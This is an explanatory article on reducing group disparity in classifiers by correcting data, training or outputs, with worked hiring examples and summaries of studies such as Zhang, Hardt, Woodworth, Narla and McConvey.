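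A company can avoid the mismatch in features by applying the same repair to each new applicant's data. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) derives conditions under which repaired data makes later models fairer, and its derivation assumes that users will repair new data this way. Repairing new data usually requires the company to know each applicant's group, and the repair becomes a permanent part of the live system.

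In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) used two methods to estimate what 83,808 Wisconsin mortgage applications would look like if race had no effect on them. Replacing both the training and test records with these estimates cut the gap in predicted approvals between Black and white applicants from 19 percentage points to about one. The gaps in error rates nearly disappeared, and the models ranked applicants almost as well as before. But because the models were scored on the altered records, the results don't show how well the predictions match lenders' actual decisions. Both methods also depend on an assumed diagram of what causes what, which may be wrong.

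Researchers who generate artificial training data face the same problem. *DECAF* (2021) requires a model trained on fair synthetic data to be unbiased on real records as well. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) warns that classifiers trained on "naively fair" data can violate demographic parity even when the data satisfies it, and *Beyond Privacy* (2023) makes the same point. A mismatch doesn't always cause a large gap, though. *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (2021) reports that models trained on corrected synthetic data gave men and women nearly equal scores on untouched income records. Average accuracy over 50 runs fell only from 85.5 to 84.1 per cent, but the F1 score, which reflects how well a model identifies positive cases, fell from 67.0 to 59.8.

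### Correct the labels, then the predictions

Zhang and colleagues turned their result into a two-phase procedure. The company chooses a tolerance, such as 0.05, and checks whether the label gap plus the error bias falls within it. If not, the company corrects the labels until their gap is within the tolerance and trains a new classifier on them. It then measures the new classifier's error bias against the corrected labels and adds the remaining label gap. If the total is still too large, the company adjusts the classifier's predictions. It has to correct the labels first because changing them also changes the errors of any classifier trained on them.

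Zhang and colleagues corrected the labels by massaging, which swaps the labels of borderline cases. They adjusted the predictions with RandomFlip, a simple algorithm that reverses some of the classifier's decisions at random, with a separate probability for each group. In the example with 25 positive labels per group, men have a net error of 0.05 and women −0.07. Bringing each group's net error within 0.025 of zero is enough to keep the total within 0.05.

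The company would therefore reject each of the 30 shortlisted men with a probability between 8.3 and 16.7 per cent, and shortlist each of the 82 rejected women with a probability between 5.5 and 8.5 per cent. At the lower ends of these ranges, it would expect to shortlist 27.5 of every 100 men and 22.5 of every 100 women, which just meets the tolerance, and at the upper ends, 25 of each.

Flipping at random wastes most of the places it gives to women, because only 9 of the 82 rejected women have positive labels. If the company closed the gap completely, accuracy against the corrected labels would fall from 89 per cent to about 87 for men and 84 for women. Two identical applicants could also get different decisions. Zhang and colleagues chose RandomFlip because it works with any classifier and was enough to test their theory. They note that researchers could adapt more refined methods for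 balancing error rates, such as the one by Hardt and colleagues.

### The experiment on Adult

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on an artificial population so that they could calculate the true gap. They built it by reducing each attribute in the Adult dataset to two values and fitting a causal model to the data. In this population, men were 13 percentage points more likely than women to have a high income. Zhang and colleagues then drew training sets of three sizes from it, 100 of each, and measured the average gap in a decision tree's predictions across the whole population. They tolerated a gap of up to 5 percentage points.

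| Training records | No correction | Labels corrected | Labels corrected, predictions flipped | Features repaired, predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.139 | 0.068 | 0.015 | 0.092 |
| 2,000 | 0.130 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.138 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.107 |

Massaging left an average gap of 0.004 or less in the training labels, but the predictions still had a gap of 0.061 to 0.068. Label correction removed about half of the original disparity and narrowly missed the tolerance. The remaining gap barely shrank as the training sets grew from 500 to 10,000 records, so small samples are unlikely to explain it. Adding the flips reduced the gap to between 0.013 and 0.016.

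Feature repair followed by flipping left a gap of 0.092 to 0.107, about twice the tolerance. This supports the warning about unrepaired applicants, but the comparison has a weakness because the flipping probabilities come from the classifier's predictions on the modified training data. The classifier makes different predictions from raw features, so the flips corrected a gap of the wrong size. The company could probably close much more of the gap by setting the probabilities using unrepaired records. The result is therefore a stronger reason to adjust predictions using the kind of data the model will receive in use than to avoid combining feature repair with output correction.

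The evidence is also limited to one dataset with simplified attributes and, after correction, to one type of classifier. Zhang and colleagues reported no accuracy figures, leaving those and other repair methods to future work.

### What does correcting the labels first add?

The experiment did not test training on the original labels and only flipping predictions. The identity suggests that this could also have met the tolerance, which requires the sum of the two terms to be small. A company could leave a label gap of 13 points in place and change enough decisions to offset it. The identity shows that data correction alone is not always enough, but not that a company needs both phases.

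Correcting the labels first reduces the amount of flipping needed. With 10,000 records, flipping alone would have had to reduce the gap by 0.125, from 0.138 to 0.013. After label correction, it had to reduce the gap by only 0.048. Because every flip is random, needing fewer of them could avoid a substantial loss of accuracy. But training on corrected labels also moves the model away from the original labels, and without accuracy figures it is unclear which approach loses more accuracy.

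The benefit of correcting labels depends partly on whether the original labels were wrong. Suppose the company's recruiters habitually underrated women with career breaks. Corrected labels could teach the model to rank those women higher and shortlist suitable candidates it would otherwise have missed. Random flips would also add women to the shortlist, but regardless of suitability. If the original labels were accurate, label correction loses this advantage and, like random flips, trades accuracy for a smaller gap. Even if the labels were biased, the corrections have to be made to the people who were mislabeled, and equal base rates do not show that they were.

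*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) gives a statistical argument for working in two steps. It shows that training a classifier under a fairness constraint uses a limited sample inefficiently, and offers a two-step procedure that comes within a constant factor of the best possible. However, this argument is about estimating a fair classifier from limited data, and gives no reason to correct the labels first.

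### Recent tests of pre-processing alone

Newer studies also show that a model can still treat groups differently after the gap in its training labels is removed. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) compared four methods in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*. One of them, reweighing, cut the gap in the labels to zero on Adult (from 19.5 percentage points), COMPAS (from 13.5) and German Credit (from 7.5). On Adult, they also trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and tested it at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Reweighing brought selection rates closer to equal across that range, with similar accuracy. Reweighing alone therefore helped a great deal for this model and dataset, but some differences in error rates remained.

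A gap of zero can also be meaningless. Learned fair representations, one of the methods, re-encodes each record to hide group membership. On German Credit it gave all 1,000 borrowers a positive label, which made the groups equal but the data useless for training. Feature repair left the label gap on Adult unchanged at 19.5 points, as expected, since it doesn't change labels. Zhang and colleagues had reported a near-zero data gap after a similar repair, so their figure presumably reflects only the part of the gap that the repaired features could predict.

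Reweighing did less well in a larger test by Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on 11 datasets, using 20 splits of each. They compared reweighing's standard weights with equal weights and with weights tuned by a search algorithm that repeatedly trained the model and checked its accuracy and fairness. They scored each method by the area its Pareto frontier covered, with a larger area meaning better combinations of accuracy and fairness. Overall, the standard weights did not differ significantly from equal weights. The tuned weights beat both on 10 of the 11 datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when the fairness goal concerned false negatives.

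The tuned weights had an advantage in this comparison. The search tried up to 1,000 weightings for each split, while the standard formula gives only one, and a method that covers a wider range of trade-offs tends to cover a larger area. Sohn and colleagues note that reweighing scored lowest on the same kind of measure in their tests because its frontier was a single point. This advantage does not explain why the standard weights failed to beat equal weights, since each of those methods gives only one weighting. The finding fits the identity, because a formula based only on groups and labels cannot account for the errors a particular model will make, whereas tuning can.

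Tuning for demographic parity can also lead to levelling down. Saini and colleagues give an invented example with two people in group A and four in group B. At first the model selects nobody from A and three people from B. After reweighting, it selects only one person from B and still nobody from A, so nobody gains. Yet the gap in selection rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25, and accuracy stays at 67 per cent.

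The type of model also matters. Sohn and colleagues tested several pre-processing methods with five kinds of classifier on three census datasets. Reweighing did well with boosting, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects earlier errors, but other methods did better with the other classifiers. Some classifiers cannot use weights, including the usual form of k-nearest neighbours, which copies the majority label of the most similar records, so reweighing would have no effect on them. A method that randomises labels worked well with boosting but failed badly with nearest neighbours.

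Their theory helps explain this. It considers a data owner who repairs a dataset using one model, then shares it with others who train their own models. These later models are sure to be fairer only if the improvement in the owner's model outweighs several possible losses, including each model's error in fitting the repaired labels and the simpler model's loss of accuracy on the original data. A close fit preserves the repaired labels' independence from the protected attribute, but errors from a poor fit can bring the dependence back. The theory also assumes that small changes in a person's features produce only limited changes in the prediction, which may not hold for tree-based models. When Sohn and colleagues left out the boosting model, results generally became more consistent across classifiers.

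Improving group fairness measures may also fail to help the people a model rejects. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) examines recourse, meaning the changes a rejected applicant would have to make to be accepted. Across five credit datasets, reweighting and resampling changed the usual fairness measures, but improvements in those measures did not reliably make recourse fairer. On one measure of the burden of recourse, the average gap between groups rose from 0.0076 without any intervention to 0.0121 with reweighting and 0.0125 with uniform resampling. On another, it rose from 0.200 to 0.234 and 0.270, respectively.

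## What is left when only the learner or only the outputs are corrected?

After the data are corrected, the learner can still make errors that favour one group. A fairness constraint during training limits those errors directly, but the algorithm measures the gap between groups on the training records, usually with an approximation and often against the recruiters' own labels. A model can therefore satisfy its constraint and still treat new applicants unequally.

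### Constraints that hold only on the training records

Suppose the training records contain 60 suitable men and 40 suitable women, and the company wants their true positive rates to be within two percentage points of each other. In the long run, one candidate model would shortlist 80 per cent of suitable men and 70 per cent of suitable women. In samples this small, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about nine points, so this model has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing to meet the limit. An algorithm that searches thousands of models is likely to find some that pass only by luck, and the company cannot tell which ones from the training records alone.

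Exponentiated gradient has this weakness. In practice, it replaces every expected value in its constraints with an average over the training set, as Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) explain in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*. They suggest developers could follow such methods with post-processing to improve fairness further.

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with three fairness penalties on the COMPAS data, using gender as the protected attribute. They measured how much larger the demographic parity gap was on new records than on the training records. The gap was noticeably larger on new records under all four methods, especially with little training data. Some penalties made this increase slightly smaller than in ordinary training, while others made it larger, in certain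 cases twice as large. A larger increase does not necessarily mean a less fair model. If the gap rose from 0.12 on the training records to 0.14 on new ones under ordinary training, and from 0.01 to 0.05 with a penalty, the penalised model would have twice the increase but still be much fairer, although a company relying on the training records would underestimate its gap fivefold.

Their theoretical limit on the expected shortfall depends on group size and on how sensitive the finished model is to the particular people in the training set. Group size enters through the sum 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. For 1,000 people split evenly, this sum is about 0.004. With 950 people in one group and 50 in the other, it is about 0.020, so the guarantee is five times weaker.

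A model trained to satisfy a fairness constraint exactly can still violate it on new data. In the experiments in *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024), hard limits on the selection gap tended to produce models that scored many people very close to the decision threshold. Slight changes in the data then moved people across the threshold, so the gap reopened on new records.

A company can address some of this during training. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) use one part of their algorithm to fit the model to the training data and another to enforce the constraints on separate validation data. They found that the constraints then held significantly better on new records. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (2020) instead presents a method for finding a classifier that stays fair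 under many different reweightings of the training set, which also gives some protection if the mix of applicants changes. But holding data back means that each measurement rests on fewer people. If the company reserves the records of half its 40 suitable women for validation, each of the remaining 20 changes the measured true positive rate by five points.

### What smooth substitutes miss

Many in-processing methods replace the gap in selection rates between groups with a smoother substitute, such as the gap in average scores, because selection rates change in jumps as the model is adjusted. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that a model can reduce this substitute gap to zero and still be very unfair.

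Suppose the company shortlists everyone who scores above zero. Four men score −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four women score 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, so the substitute shows no disparity, yet the company shortlists three of the men and one of the women. Now add 2 to every score. The averages are still equal, so the substitute still shows no disparity, but the company shortlists three men and all four women. The real gap has gone from 50 percentage points in the men's favour to 25 in the women's. Lohaus and colleagues prove that linear substitutes in general don't change when a constant is added to everyone's score, because the constant cancels out of the comparison.

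Flexible models make the problem worse because they can bring the averages together by greatly changing the scores of a few selected people, while changing hardly any decisions. When Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible models on 1,000 records from the Adult dataset, tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the real gap unless strong regularisation kept the model simple.

A closer approximation can be too strict to use. Wu and colleagues had proposed bounding the real gap from above and below with functions that are easy to optimise. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no model could satisfy both bounds if the permitted gap was 1.13 or less. Since selection rates cannot differ by more than 1, the method could guarantee only limits that every model already met.

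Their own method, SearchFair, trains with a smooth penalty but measures the gap between men and women in the model's actual decisions. It starts with one penalty strength that favours men and another that favours women, trains a model at the midpoint, measures the gap, and repeats the search in the half where the gap changes sign. On six datasets it consistently brought the gap close to zero. The only other trained models in the comparison that did as well came from a method that tackles the non-smooth problem directly. On Adult, however, every method that achieved demographic parity did so by giving nearly everyone the same prediction. Because SearchFair measures the gap on a sample, it removes the error from the smooth penalty but not the sampling error.

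Later research found that the closest approximation is not always the best. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) traces much of the discrepancy to people who score far from the threshold, like the man at −3 and the woman at 3, and recommends an S-shaped substitute that limits their influence. But *Fair and Accurate Regression* found that a very close approximation causes the opposite problem, because scores crowd around the threshold. Once adjusted for this, its close approximation did better on new data than the older, looser ones. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) favours explicit limits over penalties because the balance a penalty sets between accuracy and fairness is hard to interpret, although the limits are harder to optimise.

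Sometimes a substitute works well. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) describes a method for reducing the error of the worst-served group and tests it on predicting which customers of a Portuguese bank would open a term deposit. The models were trained on a smooth loss, but the trade-off between overall error and worst-group error had a similar shape when measured by actual mistakes. A company can check its own substitute by comparing it with the real gap in decisions on held-out data.

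### Constraints measured against biased labels

More data and a better substitute do not help if the labels are wrong. Suppose 60 of the 100 women are suitable, but the recruiters gave only 40 of them a positive label. The company trains a model to satisfy equal opportunity. The model shortlists 80 per cent of the suitable men and 32 of the 40 women with positive labels, which is also 80 per cent, so the measured gap is zero.

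The other 20 suitable women have negative labels, and a model trained on those labels might shortlist only six of them. It would then shortlist 38 of the 60 suitable women, or 63 per cent, 17 points below the rate for men. The constraint cannot correct this gap because the company recorded those 20 women as unsuitable. Equalized odds could even widen the gap, because each of the 20 whom the model shortlists counts as a false positive. If the women's false positive rate is above the men's, the constraint pushes the model to shortlist fewer of these women.

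Demographic parity avoids this error because it does not depend on the labels. But the model that selects which women to shortlist is still trained on those labels, so it would favour women like those the recruiters preferred.

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes labels of this kind at a public college in Ontario. The college records students as unsuccessful if they fail, withdraw or transfer to another institution, so a student who left for a better programme has the same label as one who failed. Every fairness measure in the study depends on this definition of success. The researchers also had no record of which students received extra support, which may have changed some outcomes.

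An independent measure can reveal disparities that measures based on the labels miss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling hiring data to equalise base rates appeared to achieve parity on the usual measures. Data from an audit study, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's group, still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent. Correcting a model's outputs to equalise error rates across groups relies on the same labels as constraining its training, so it can miss the same disparities.

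### How a derived predictor works

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the standard method for correcting outputs. The method leaves the trained model unchanged and builds a derived predictor, whose decisions depend only on the model's output, the person's group and chance. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers about people in two groups, the derived predictor has just four settings, each the probability of a favourable decision for one combination of group and original answer.

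Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.8 for group A, and rates of 0.2 and 0.7 for group B. Both rates are better for group A. The company wants equalized odds, so it needs one pair of rates that it can reach for both groups.

For each group, it can follow the model, reverse the model, accept everyone, reject everyone, or choose among these at random. No such mixture can bring group B up to A's rates. With a false positive rate of 0.1, the best true positive rate that the company can reach for group B is 0.35, by confirming half of the model's acceptances at random. It can reach B's rates for group A, however, by making A's decisions worse. If p is the chance that it confirms an acceptance in group A and q the chance that it overturns a rejection, then

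0.8p + 0.2q = 0.7 and 0.1p + 0.9q = 0.2.

The solution is p ≈ 0.843 and q ≈ 0.129. The company therefore rejects about 16 per cent of the people in group A that the model accepted, and accepts about 13 per cent of those the model rejected. With 100 suitable and 100 unsuitable people in each group, the expected results are as follows.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B, before and after |
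|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people accepted | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Unsuitable people accepted | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Total accepted | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 75% | 75% |

This is levelling down, because ten suitable people in group A lose their places to ten unsuitable people in the same group, and nobody in group B gains anything. It is also the most accurate way, measured against the company's labels, to equalise the odds by adjusting these answers.

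*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the best equalized predictor sometimes gives everyone the same answer. In this example, if fewer than about 22 per cent of each group are suitable, the most accurate equalized predictor rejects everyone. Without the equalized odds constraint, the model would remain useful for group A as long as more than 11 per cent were suitable.

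Equal opportunity is less demanding because only the true positive rates have to match. The company could raise group B's rate to 0.8 by accepting a third of the people in B whom the model rejected, which would admit 10 more suitable people and about 27 more unsuitable ones. Or it could lower group A's rate to 0.7 by rejecting one in eight of the people in A whom the model accepted, which would exclude 10 suitable people and about one unsuitable person. A program that minimizes only the number of mistakes will lower A's rate. A company that wants to help group B has to make the program penalize rejecting a suitable applicant more heavily than shortlisting an unsuitable one.

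Scores give the company more options than yes-or-no answers, because it can admit the highest-scoring people below the old cut-off instead of choosing at random. However, at each false positive rate, the best true positive rate an equalized predictor can achieve is still the lowest of the groups' best rates. Hardt and colleagues see this limit as an advantage, because poor predictions for group B now hurt the decision maker, which gives it a reason to collect better data about that group. This incentive works only if the decision maker can improve the model, which a company that buys its model from a vendor may not be able to do.

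Hardt and colleagues prove that no one can tell why a disparity exists from scores, labels and group membership alone. They describe two lending situations with identical statistics. In one, the score uses group membership through something like the language a borrower speaks at home. In the other, it uses wealth, which predicts repayment directly but differs between groups. Many people would object to using language but accept using wealth, yet a method that works only on outputs would make the same correction in both cases.

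More recent methods adjust outputs more efficiently. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) first work out which error rates are achievable for each group, then choose targets among them and change as few decisions as possible to reach them. On COMPAS and a census income dataset, they approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together while changing few decisions. They warn that estimates from small samples can make a set of constraints impossible to satisfy.

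### When the model has discarded useful information

Correcting outputs works best when the model's scores contain everything useful about each person. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the scores are the best possible predictions, no classifier that meets the same fairness condition is more accurate than the corrected one. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, by Woodworth and colleagues, shows how badly the method can do when the scores leave out useful information.

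In one version of the example, 95 of 100 men and 5 of 100 women have positive labels. A test passes 90 per cent of people with positive labels and 10 per cent of people with negative ones, whatever their sex. Sex predicts the label slightly better than the test does, so the most accurate rule does not use the test and instead accepts every man and rejects every woman. This rule is right 95 per cent of the time.

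A derived predictor cannot recover from this. The model gives all the men the same answer and all the women the same answer, so the correction cannot pick out the suitable people within either group. It can equalise the odds only by treating everyone alike, which is right 50 per cent of the time. A model that used only the test would have been right 90 per cent of the time and satisfied equalised odds without any correction.

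The result would be different if the model had kept accurate scores. A man who passes the test has a 99 per cent chance of a positive label, and a man who fails has a 68 per cent chance. For women, the figures are 32 per cent and less than 1 per cent. With a threshold of 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, the company would select exactly the people who passed. But having scores does not always make the correction work. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues restrict the model to a small number of features. The model then uses sex and drops the test, so its scores carry no more information than its yes-or-no answers. These examples show that a late correction can fail badly, but they don't show how often it does, because their base rates are extreme.

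### Constrain the training, then correct on separate data

Woodworth and colleagues recommend a two-step procedure. The company splits its records in half. It uses the first half to train the most accurate model whose true and false positive rates differ between groups by no more than a small limit. It then uses the second half to build a derived predictor to reduce the remaining gap.

Each step makes up for a weakness in the other. The training constraint makes the model use information, such as the test result, that a later correction could not recover. It also limits how much error the correction adds. If a model's error rates differ between groups by at most α, removing the gap adds at most α to its overall error. For example, a model with a gap of 5 points and an error rate of 12 per cent would have an error rate of at most 17 per cent after correction.

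The correction, in turn, deals with gaps that appear only on new data. Woodworth and colleagues prove that after constrained training alone, the gap among new applicants can grow with the number of models the algorithm chooses from. The derived predictor adjusts only four probabilities, using records held out of training, so it has little opportunity to fit chance patterns. The guaranteed limit on its remaining gap depends on the number of records with the rarest combination of group and label, not on how complicated the original model is. Halving that limit takes about four times as much data, and so does keeping it the same when suitable women make up 5 per cent of the records instead of 20.

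Some of this benefit comes from the separate data rather than from working at two stages. Cotter and colleagues also used a second dataset to make constraints hold better on new records, and they did so entirely within training. But a company that can no longer retrain its model can't use that method, whereas it can repeat a correction to the model's outputs whenever it has new labelled outcomes.

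The main difficulty is that the training step requires a search that is computationally impractical for almost any useful family of models. Woodworth and colleagues show that it remains hard even for simple linear models. In practice a company would use a smooth substitute, which brings back the gap that Lohaus and colleagues described, and the full guarantee would no longer apply. The paper gives proofs but no experiments. Other papers have adapted the procedure. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020), for example, uses it when developers have only a privacy-protected version of each person's group.

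### Eight evaluations of one output correction

In September 2026, Narla published a broad test of post-processing alone. Its eight evaluations cover criminal justice, income, law school, consumer lending, agricultural lending, healthcare, education and a benchmark collection. Two of them use the same law-school records, so there are seven independent sources. Narla trained two or three standard models for each evaluation, which gave 21 combinations of model and evaluation. Narla then applied ThresholdOptimizer, which sets a separate, sometimes randomized, threshold for each group.

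The tool usually helped when the original disparity was large. Among the 14 combinations that started with a demographic parity difference above 0.2, it reduced the difference in nine and increased it in five. Among the four that started below 0.05, it increased the difference in three.

| Evaluation and model | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 0.351 | 0.030 |
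| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 | 0.714 |
| Education, random forest | 0.235 | 0.363 |
| Healthcare, random forest | 0.089 | 0.253 |
| Agricultural lending, gradient boosting | 0.009 | 0.031 |

Most of the bad results had more to do with how disparity was measured than with the method. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the study measured the gap between the most and least favoured groups regardless of their size. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap for the COMPAS model in the table fell from 0.385 to 0.187, and 13 of the 14 high-disparity combinations improved.

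The remaining exception was the random forest in the education data. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same records that trained the models. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are poor predictors of its scores on new people. With thresholds chosen on held-out records, the difference fell from 0.235 to 0.007. For the random forest in the healthcare data, it fell from 0.086 to 0.037. These results support Woodworth and colleagues' advice to correct on separate data, although the held-out thresholds gave smaller improvements for the other types of model in those two evaluations.

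The evidence of harm to models that were already nearly fair is weaker. It comes from three combinations. One worsened by only 0.001, and none ended above 0.031. Two of the three compare types of business in agricultural lending, not groups of people.

Narrowing the gap sometimes made models much less accurate. On the law-school records in the benchmark collection, all three models cut the gap by at least 96 per cent, but gradient boosting lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy while the random forest lost 1.0.

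The consumer-lending results show that a fairness ratio can improve while outcomes get worse. Before the correction, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quartile as for those in the highest. After it, the ratio was 0.97, but the model predicted that about 40 per cent of borrowers in every quartile would default, up from less than 4 per cent. Only 20 per cent of the loans in the data had defaulted. If a lender refused everyone the model flagged, borrowers at every income level would be worse off. The fairness constraint may not be the main reason for the increase in predicted defaults. ThresholdOptimizer also changed the goal from ordinary accuracy to balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight and so tends to increase predictions of the rarer outcome. Narla did not test the new goal without the constraint, so the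 study cannot separate the two effects.

### A college that cannot change its model

The other September 2026 study looks at an institution that can correct only a model's outputs. Many colleges buy software that predicts which students are at risk of not finishing, and advisers use the predictions to decide whom to contact. McConvey and colleagues could not run their tests on an Ontario college's own system, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records. They treated the replica as a vendor's product that they could not inspect or retrain, and tested six correction methods on held-out records from 42,138 students.

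A positive prediction here means the student will succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom the system marks as on track, so it doesn't prompt an adviser to contact them.

One method, which changes selected predictions to satisfy a fairness limit, met its goal of bringing the true positive rates of all gender groups within five percentage points of each other.

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
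|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.931 | 0.995 |
| False positive rate | 0.561 | 0.837 | 0.406 | 0.734 |

The method closed the gap by predicting success for nearly everyone. The published rates imply that about 31 of every 100 men did not complete their programme. The system missed 12 or 13 of them before the correction and 22 or 23 after it. The gap between women and men was only 3.5 points before the correction. The limit may have required such drastic changes because of a third group, 42 test students whose gender was unknown and whose true positive rate was 0.667. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases like this, where the figures on a dashboard converge while the errors that students experience persist or get worse.

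For domestic and international students, the same method could strictly meet the five-point limit only by predicting failure for every student, which equalises the error rates but makes the predictions useless. With a ten-point limit, it changed only 76 predictions.

Another method equalised the share of students predicted to succeed by setting a 50 per cent target for every group. The true positive rate for international students fell from 0.981 to 0.500. The method would have flagged about half of all students for help, when advisers could realistically handle between 8 and 25 per cent. McConvey and colleagues chose the 50 per cent target, and a higher one would have flagged fewer students, so this result reflects that choice more than the effect of equalising rates in general.

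Two methods helped the wrong group because of how McConvey and colleagues had implemented them. Both require the user to specify which group is disadvantaged, and the researchers had programmed them to select the smallest. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 91.6 per cent of them, compared with 75.6 per cent of domestic students. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their false positive rate from 0.563 to 0.773. The other, reject-option classification, widened the gap in predicted success from 16 percentage points to about 21. When the researchers set it to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success, the gap shrank to 8.6 points, but the system then missed more struggling domestic students. A college could make the same mistake if it applied a correction without checking which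 group needed it.

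## Could one stage be enough in principle?

Many of the failures described so far have ordinary explanations. Narla set a random forest's thresholds on its own training records, the college study aimed two corrections at the wrong group, and reweighing uses a formula that ignores the model. A company with a poor intervention might therefore need a better one rather than a second one, and theory supports this argument. If the company knows each applicant's true chance of a positive label, there is a most accurate rule for any permitted gap in selection rates. The company can obtain that rule by changing only the data, only the training or only the outputs, so a second stage would add nothing.

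### The best rule under a demographic parity limit

Write η for an applicant's true probability of a positive label, given their features and group. With no fairness limit, the most accurate rule shortlists everyone whose η is above 0.5. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the most accurate rule when the selection rates of two groups may differ only by a set amount. For the hiring company, it is:

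shortlist a man if η > 1/2 + t / (2 × men's share of applicants)

shortlist a woman if η > 1/2 − t / (2 × women's share of applicants)

Here t is the single number closest to zero that brings the gap within the limit. If the gap is already within the limit, t is zero and both cut-offs stay at 0.5.

Rejecting a man whose η is 0.58 lowers the chance of a correct decision from 58 to 42 per cent, and so does shortlisting a woman whose η is 0.42. To close the gap with the least loss of accuracy, the rule starts with the people whose η is nearest 0.5 and works outwards, keeping the accuracy lost per point of gap closed by the next change equal in the two groups. With equal numbers of men and women, the two cut-offs move equally far. In a smaller group, each person makes up more of the selection rate, so each change closes more of the gap and the cut-off moves further. Zeng and colleagues prove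 the rule with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about finding the most powerful statistical test at a fixed rate of false alarms.

Suppose the men's probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 and the women's from 0 to 0.8, so the base rates are still 60 and 40 per cent. With equal numbers of men and women, the best rules are as follows.

| Permitted gap | Men's cut-off | Women's cut-off | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Accuracy |
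|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 71.25% |
| 20 points | 0.52 | 0.48 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 71.20% |
| 5 points | 0.58 | 0.42 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 70.45% |
| Zero | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.00% |

Closing the first five points of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, and closing the last five lowers it by 0.45. Zeng and colleagues prove that the accuracy lost per point never falls as the limit on the gap tightens. If women were only a fifth of the applicants, the cut-offs for a gap of zero would be 0.54 for men and 0.34 for women, so the women's cut-off would be four times as far from 0.5 as the men's.

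Limiting the gap between groups in true positive rates, false positive rates or both also leads to group-specific cut-offs on η, though the formulas differ. When many applicants have exactly the same probability, the best rule may have to choose among them at random.

### Three routes to the same cut-offs

Post-processing is the obvious approach. The company estimates η for everyone, then searches for the value of t that brings the measured gap within the limit.

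To reach the same rule during training, the company gives false positives a weight of 0.6 and false negatives a weight of 0.4 for men, and reverses the weights for women. Shortlisting a man whose probability is η has an expected loss of 0.6 × (1 − η), and rejecting him has one of 0.4 × η. Shortlisting has the lower expected loss only when η is above 0.6, which is the best cut-off for men in the last row of the table.

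Pre-processing applies the same numbers as sampling rates. The company keeps 40% of the suitable men and 60% of the unsuitable men, which turns 60 suitable and 40 unsuitable men into 24 of each. In the new data, a positive label is more likely than a negative one only for men whose original η was above 0.6. An ordinary model trained on this data with the usual 0.5 threshold therefore makes the same decisions as the other two methods.

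The resampled groups here happen to have equal base rates, but that alone does not ensure equal selection rates, since reweighing also equalises base rates and, as shown earlier, can still leave a gap. The method of Zeng and colleagues avoids such a gap by training a model on the resampled data, measuring the gap in its decisions, adjusting t and repeating. It changes only the data, but it tunes that change to one learner's outputs. The proof therefore gives little assurance of equal selection rates to a company that balances its records once and hands them to another team.

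In a simulation with 10,000 training records, resampling, adjusted costs and adjusted thresholds all came close to the theoretical optimum. With a permitted gap of 10 points between groups, each method produced an average gap of 10 points and an accuracy of 73.5 or 73.6 per cent, against a theoretical best of 73.6. The methods differed a little more on real data, where Zeng and colleagues trained small neural networks on 50 random splits of each dataset. On Adult, with the permitted gap set to zero, the average gap was 0.8 percentage points with resampling, 1.7 with adjusted costs and 0.6 with adjusted thresholds. On COMPAS, which is much smaller, all three left gaps of about three points. Some of that gap is sampling noise, since two groups in a finite test set rarely have identical rates.

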